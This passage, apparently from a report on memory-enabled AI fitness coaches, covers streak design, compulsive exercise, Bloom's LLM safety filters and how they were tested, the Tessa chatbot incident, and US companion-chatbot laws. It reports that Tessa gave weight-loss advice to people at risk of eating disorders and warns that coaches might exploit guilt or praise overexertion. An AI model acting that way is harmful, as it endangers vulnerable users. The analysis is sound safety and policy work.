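Many counters display a streak, the number of days or weeks in a row that the user has met a target. In *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2023) found in seven studies that people were more likely to continue an activity if a log showed an intact streak than a broken one, even when they had done the same amount. This was because they came to treat the streak as a goal in itself. A break put people off more when they blamed themselves for it, and less when the app let them repair the streak.

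Those studies measured what people did next, so they are only indirect evidence about guilt. They suggest that a broken streak leads many people to do less. Someone prone to compulsive exercise is probably in more danger of doing too much, such as running on a sore knee to keep a streak going. Experiments with ordinary consumers can't show how often that happens.

When a Bloom user misses a workout, flowers from earlier weeks stay in the garden, whereas a streak counter goes back to zero. Interviews give some idea of how this gentler design feels. One user told Jörke and colleagues that Bloom, unlike other apps, had not made them feel pressured or guilty. Another learned to think of a bad day as one day among many. But participants joined the study because they wanted to be more active, so the interviews are not evidence about people who already can't bear to rest.

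Holding users accountable can make them feel guilty, as if they owe the coach an explanation. That guilt may get a reluctant walker moving. But it is also one of the signs of compulsive exercise, and users who exercise compulsively need less of it.

### Old targets and rising totals

Memory could make matters worse if it leads a coach to keep promoting a target that is no longer sensible. Suppose Nadia tells her coach in January that she wants to lose five kilos, and by May she has lost them. If the coach still has that goal stored, it may go on congratulating her on small dinners and long runs. Bhatia's experience suggests a worse risk, that a coach might treat a single remark about skipping dinner after a missed run as a routine and ask every evening whether the user was keeping it up.

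A coach could also learn to use a person's weaknesses. If its notes record that guilt gets someone to exercise, a model told to personalise its messages might well appeal to guilt. Users may even ask to be coached this way. Lee began by asking ChatGPT for "compensatory plans" whenever he skipped training, and after he missed one long run, it spread the distance over other days. That request is ordinary for someone training for a race, but it would be a symptom in someone who feels compelled to make up for every missed session.

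On the other hand, memory may be the only way for software to notice a problem that builds up slowly. Owen, an invented user, might send his coach these messages over three months:

| Week | What Owen tells the coach | Exercise that week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He did all three runs and feels good | 90 minutes |
| 5 | He now runs on rest days too, because it clears his head | 210 minutes |
| 9 | He got up at five to make up for a birthday dinner | 330 minutes |
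| 12 | His shin hurts, but missing a day feels worse | 400 minutes |

A coach with no memory could reasonably congratulate Owen in weeks 1 and 5, and perhaps even in week 9. By week 12 it should notice the pain and tell him to rest, but it couldn't tell that the problem had been building for two months. A coach with all four notes in its context could see the pattern and ask about it earlier.

Sensor history alone would not be enough to distinguish Owen from Lee, because a watch would record a steep rise for both. Lee's weekly distance rose even faster than Owen's exercise time, but he was training for a race and cut his running by about half the following month. Owen's comments about the dinner and the missed days set him apart.

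Whether a coach could notice compulsive exercise would also depend on the design of its memory. Bloom's coach, Beebo, could in principle compare week 12 with week 1. The WhatsApp coach from Columbia might not retrieve a remark about a birthday dinner when it searches for notes about shin pain. Even with every note available, the model would have to look for a trend instead of just answering the latest message, and then raise the subject without suggesting that every keen runner is ill. None of the trials of coaches has tested whether a model can do this.

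### Bloom's safety filters

Jörke and colleagues tested whether software can catch a harmful reply before the user sees it. They first interviewed four people with relevant experience, including a trainee clinical psychologist and a former health coach, and drew up five categories of harm. For each category, they used examples to prompt a language model to judge whether a reply from Beebo was harmful. If any of these filters flags a reply, the app uses another prompt to rewrite it before sending it.

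Two of the categories relate directly to compulsive exercise. One covers body image and eating disorders, including unhealthy weight-loss goals. The other covers negative mindsets, such as exercising out of guilt or a lack of self-worth. Beebo is supposed to avoid endorsing such motives and, where appropriate, to suggest a more positive perspective.

The researchers tested the filters on pairs of messages, each with a user's message and the coach's reply. They prepared 400 pairs themselves, partly with a language model, and used them to adjust the filters. Ten outside researchers then wrote another 100. Half of the pairs in each category contained a harmful reply.

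| Category | Harmful replies caught, team's 400 pairs | Harmful replies caught, outsiders' 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm or overexertion | 96% | 88% |
| Body image and eating disorders | 89% | 100% |
| Other mental health concerns | 100% | 90% |
| Negative mindsets and feedback | 97% | 100% |
| Inaccurate or out-of-scope advice | 98% | 100% |

These are good results, but the perfect scores are based on only about ten harmful replies per category in the outsiders' pairs. A filter that missed one harmful reply in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. On the larger set, the body-image filter missed roughly one harmful reply in nine, the worst result of any category.

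The filters also flagged harmless replies. On the outsiders' pairs, the writers had labelled 22% of the flagged replies safe. Jörke and colleagues then changed seven of the 100 labels from safe to harmful, which cut the figure to about 10%. These corrections may well have been right, but they were all changes that could make the filters look better.

False alarms would make up a much larger share of warnings in ordinary use, where harmful replies are rarer. On the team's own pairs, the filters caught 98% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 12% of safe ones. If one reply in 100 were harmful, 10,000 replies would produce about 98 correct warnings and nearly 1,200 false ones. The real number of false warnings would probably be lower, because the team deliberately made many of its examples hard to judge. But needless rewriting can still do harm. One Bloom user complained that the coach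 told them to see a doctor whenever they mentioned not feeling well, and people who get that answer often enough may stop mentioning pain.

Rewriting seemed to work almost perfectly. About 1% of the harmful replies in the team's set were still rated harmful afterwards, and even fewer in the outsiders' set. However, the same filters judged the rewritten replies, so a filter that can't recognise a certain kind of harm will miss it there too.

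The test's biggest limitation for a coach with memory is that each example was a single exchange. Congratulating Owen on an extra run in week 5 is harmless on its own, and a filter that judges one reply at a time would be right to allow it. Repeating those congratulations for weeks as his exercise quadrupled would be harmful. The four-week trial of Bloom could not test for this pattern, because the researchers recruited people with low or moderate activity. They sensibly describe Bloom as unsuitable for highly active people, but a commercial coach has to serve anyone who buys the watch.

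Jörke and colleagues present their results as a reduction in risk, not proof that the coach is safe. The results apply only to the model and filters they tested, and companies often change both.

### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States learned in 2023 how much such a change can matter. Its chatbot, Tessa, was meant to help people avoid developing an eating disorder and originally worked from a script. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, had tested it on 700 women at high risk. Women who used the chatbot became slightly less worried about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list, and the difference remained after six months.

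In spring 2023 the charity announced that it would close its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently voted to form a union. It planned to keep offering Tessa. In late May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder herself, tried the chatbot and posted its advice to lose weight, cut calories and weigh herself regularly. The charity took Tessa offline within days.

Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added generative AI to it after the trial, so Tessa could produce answers that nobody had written or checked. The charity's chief executive said the charity had not known about the change and would not have approved it. The trial was therefore poor evidence about the chatbot Maxwell used, although both versions had the same name and purpose.

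Tessa gave Maxwell much the same advice that many people get from a doctor or a magazine, but it was dangerous because the people asking Tessa were likely to have eating disorders. AI fitness coaches give advice about weight every day, and they can adjust it for a user with an eating disorder only if the user has mentioned the disorder and the coach has stored it.

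## Laws and design rules for systems that remember

From 2027, New York and California will limit what many chatbots can remember about children, and only California's law makes an exception for safety. For users a company has confirmed are adults, both states require certain notices and a plan for responding to suicidal users, but neither limits what a coach can remember or how warm it can be.

### Which coaches count as companions

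California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

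New York's law came into force slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Its definition, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), is narrower. An AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

1. It retains information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and encourage continued use.
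2. It asks unprompted questions about emotions.
3. It keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The table applies both definitions to three invented products. The counter displays steps and streaks. The training-only coach talks with users but saves only their workouts and plans. The warm coach also saves what users say about their moods and families, and asks about it later.

| Part of the definition | Counter | Training-only coach | Warm coach |
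|---|---|---|---|
| California: converses, with adaptive, human-like replies | No | Yes | Yes |
| California: can meet social needs | No | Arguable | Yes |
| New York: retains information to personalise and encourage use | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| New York: asks unprompted questions about emotions | No | Not if it keeps to training | Yes |
| New York: keeps up a dialogue about personal matters | No | Arguable | Yes |
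| Covered? | By neither law | Possibly by California's | By both |

A coach meant only for training is hard to classify under California's definition of a companion chatbot. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) point out that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on its makers' intent. They think it covers any system that can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when prompted. A coach built on a general language model might console a user who mentions a divorce, even if it saves only the day's mileage. The developer could have it decline such conversations to strengthen the case that it isn't a companion, but an upset user might find that hurtful.

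In New York, the same coach could legally count as a companion if it asks about the user's emotions. "Did you run on Thursday?" is not about emotions, but "How did the run feel?" could be about the user's legs or their mood. The WhatsApp coach from Columbia routinely asked how an activity had felt.

New York's definition requires memory, so it would exclude a very warm coach that forgot every conversation. Yet in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a model's warmth affected attachment more than its memory did. California's definition might cover such a coach, because the word "including" can introduce examples instead of requirements, though Eichen and Leong treat recall as necessary.

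Neither state exempts fitness or health apps as such. Both exempt customer service bots and tools for a business's internal use. California also exempts bots used only for purposes such as productivity and analysis of source information, some video game characters and simple voice-controlled speakers. New York exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company could argue that its coach merely analyses a training log, but that argument would be hard to make if the coach also tried to motivate people.

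### What companies owe adult users

New York requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. According to Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), this notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

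Companies in both states must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm, including a referral to crisis services. New York's text, as published by Counsel Stack, mentions the 988 crisis line as an example. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

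These rules would change little about an ordinary coach. Someone who used a coach as briefly as Bloom's users did would see New York's notice once a day and never reach the three-hour reminder. Knowing that a coach is software may not prevent reliance. Most people in Kirk and colleagues' trial saw the model as a tool, yet sadness at the end of each week still tended to rise. The crisis protocols concern suicide and self-harm, so a company could comply even if its coach congratulated Owen on exercising through shin pain.

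Officials have begun to press chatbot companies, though the largest case relies on older laws. In November 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wrote to AI companies to remind them of the companion law (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Laws against deceiving consumers could also apply to a coach that isn't a companion, for example if its maker exaggerated what it could do.

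Twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Until now, Californians' right to delete their data has covered only information that a business collected directly from them. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that a new law, SB 923, extends this right to information the business collected about them. For an AI coach, that might include records obtained from another company.

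### What a coach may remember about a child

California's governor signed a second chatbot law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, in September 2026. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses the same definition of a companion as SB 243. From 1 July 2027, companies must turn off "persistent conversational memory" for children by default, and only a parent can turn it on. The law defines this memory as the use of earlier conversations in later ones, excluding information needed to keep the child safe or to enable the user's preferences.

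New York's newer law, which Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is stricter and starts on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans 12 kinds of chatbot feature for users under 18. It covers any generative AI system that converses and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it would include the training-only coach. One banned feature is using information about a user's health, wellbeing or personal matters that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session. The text makes no exception for safety or for a parent's consent.

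Suppose Nadia is 15 and uses a warm coach. The table gives a plain reading of what the coach could use from last week.

| Information from last week | California, unless a parent turns memory on | New York |
|---|---|---|
| She said her knee was sore | Allowed, if needed for her safety | Banned |
| She said she wants to run again by the end of the month | Possibly allowed, as a preference | Probably banned |
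| She said she had argued with her sister | Banned | Banned |
| Her watch recorded no runs | Allowed, because it isn't a conversation | Unclear |

The last row is unclear in New York because the ban covers information "acquired from the user", and a court could rule either way on whether that includes watch readings. If it does, the law could prevent a coach from telling a teenager how this week's mileage compares with last week's, although a counter could still display the comparison.

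The text bans chatbots from using sensitive health information about minors. It doesn't mention storing it, although Hochul said chatbots would no longer be able to keep it. Either way, the coach couldn't use a note about Nadia's knee. It could instead start every session by asking whether anything hurts. That would be tedious and would work only if she remembered to mention the knee each time, but it would be safer than suggesting a run without asking.

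Other parts of the New York law are awkward for AI coaches. A chatbot must not imply that it has a professional relationship with a minor or is an authority figure, and calling it a "coach" arguably does that. The law also bans flattery, and penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The state's attorney general can issue regulations, which may settle some of these questions.

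Adam's Law is more detailed and in places more lenient. A company can apparently leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective controls, such as ones that stop the chatbot from returning to topics the company has identified as risky. But some of the law's rules would make it harder for a coach to hold a child accountable. Push notifications are off by default, so a coach could not remind a child about Thursday's run unless a parent allowed it. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from suggesting that a child needs to return often, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or trying to treat a child's health problems. A coach could probably ask about a sore knee and suggest seeing a doctor, but a programme of knee exercises might count as treatment.

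The bill's safety exception was less clear in an earlier version. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the June 2026 version would have put children's chats in an "ephemeral mode" by default and required companies to delete them within 48 hours. The Columbia coach held its sessions 48 hours apart, so under that rule it would have lost each conversation at about the time the next one began. The final version dropped the deletion rule and explicitly allowed companies to keep information needed for safety.

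When Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, it deletes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Most of the replacement rules don't start until six months later.

A fitness company can avoid most of these requirements by admitting only adults, as Google does with its coach, but it still has to check users' ages. In California, an app will largely be able to rely on an age signal from the phone. In New York, a user's own declaration of being an adult isn't enough, and a company must apply the rules for minors to anyone whose age it hasn't checked. A coach may therefore forget some adults' injuries because they haven't proved their age.

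### Proposals to cap emotional memory

Shi and colleagues argue that laws like SB 243 are aimed at the wrong products and the wrong timescale. They want the laws to clearly cover general-purpose assistants, since people can drift into emotional conversations with any chatbot. This criticism is weaker than it appears, because California's definition already depends on what a chatbot can do, and Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The criticism about timescale is stronger, because a notice every three hours does nothing about a habit that builds over months in two-minute sessions.

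Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap cross-session memory in emotionally supportive conversations because they believe it builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. They don't specify how much a chatbot should be allowed to remember, or for how long.

The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues offer little support for the cap, because memory barely affected attachment in either. A cap would also not change the model's warmth. However, neither trial can rule out the gradual drift from training to personal matters that worries Shi and colleagues. Kirk and colleagues also studied only adults, so their results are weak evidence against memory limits for children, who might respond differently.

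For a coach, the cap could also make users less safe, because people often mention injuries when they are upset. In week 12, Owen said his shin hurt but missing a day felt worse. If the cap applied to the whole conversation, the coach would forget the shin pain. If it applied only to feelings, the coach would remember the pain but forget his dread of resting, which was among the best evidence that his exercise had become compulsive.

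A more precise rule would let a coach consult such remarks to check whether a plan is safe, but not bring them up to start a conversation or persuade the user to stay. California's exception for safety information comes close, but it applies only to children and sets no standard for deciding what safety requires.

Shi and colleagues also propose telling users at sign-up that the system may change whom they turn to for support, and notifying them when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. If emotional conversations were as rare with a coach as with general chatbots, many of these shift notices would be false alarms, even with a fairly accurate detector. Even a correct notice could hurt someone who has just admitted to feeling ashamed of their body, because they may take it as a sign that they have said too much.

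Another proposal is to separate emotional support from engagement metrics, such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. It suits fitness coaches well, because trials of relational agents found that people can use a coach more without exercising more. But companies would need a different measure of success. Minutes of exercise would be a poor choice for someone like Owen, so a company could measure whether people kept to a sensible plan, including rest days.

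The last proposal is for independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with less human contact and more loneliness. These audits would have the same problem as the Character.AI survey, because lonely people may use chatbots more in the first place. Adam's Law instead requires audits of whether a company follows its child-safety rules. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032, so it would miss most start-ups that make coaches.

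OpenAI, whose model powered both research coaches, publicly supported Adam's Law, which creates a legal duty to keep chatbots from encouraging emotional reliance in children. In *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) quotes the company as saying that the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The duty doesn't extend to adults, who took part in nearly all the research on reliance and are the only people who can use Google's coach.

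### Designs that might reduce reliance

Developers could separate training facts from personal disclosures. Suppose Nadia says she skipped Thursday's run because she had argued with her sister, and that her knee is still stiff. The software would divide this into two records:

1. The training record would say that she missed Thursday for a family reason and that her knee was stiff. The coach would always have access to it.
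2. The personal record would mention the argument. The software would save it only with her permission, delete it after a set time and retrieve it only if she raised the subject.

This would preserve most of memory's practical value and give the coach fewer reasons to ask about her family. But some facts belong in both records. An eating disorder is very private, but a coach that makes plans without that information could do harm. No coaching trial has compared separate records with a single one. The nearest example is CareCall, which remembers only a few everyday subjects. Some users still became fond of it, so limiting the subjects may not be enough to prevent attachment.

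Letting users view and delete memories, as WHOOP does, mainly helps them fix errors. Nadia could correct the note "has a knee condition, avoids running" in a few seconds if she saw it. But this only works if people look at the list, and someone who relies heavily on a coach is unlikely to delete the notes that make it feel close. None of the trials tested whether such controls reduce reliance or improve advice.

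Reducing warmth has the best evidence behind it, from Kirk and colleagues' trial and from FitTrack's comparison of the two Lauras. Some people may quit as a result, though the Columbia study found only weak evidence of this. A coach that is ordinarily polite but doesn't claim to have feelings or to miss the user would probably keep most of the benefit.

Developers could also rely less on the coach for motivation and more on displays or other people. Bloom's users liked the garden on their lock screen, but everyone in the trial had it, so its separate effect is unknown. The evidence on sharing progress with other people is mixed, but a coach that suggested running with a neighbour would at least not be replacing the neighbour's company.

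Finally, a coach could check in less often over time so that the user needs it less. It might check in weekly for two months, then fortnightly, then monthly, and return to weekly check-ins if the user asked or stopped exercising. Memory would let the coach resume an old plan without starting again. This also fits self-determination theory, since the user would gradually have to rely less on outside pressure.

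The drop in activity after FitTrack ended illustrates the danger of stopping abruptly. The human coaches in the diabetes prevention trial tapered their sessions, but the trial did not compare this with a constant schedule. To find out whether tapering works, a company could randomly assign users to constant or decreasing check-ins, then turn off the coach for both groups and compare how many in each were still exercising three months later.
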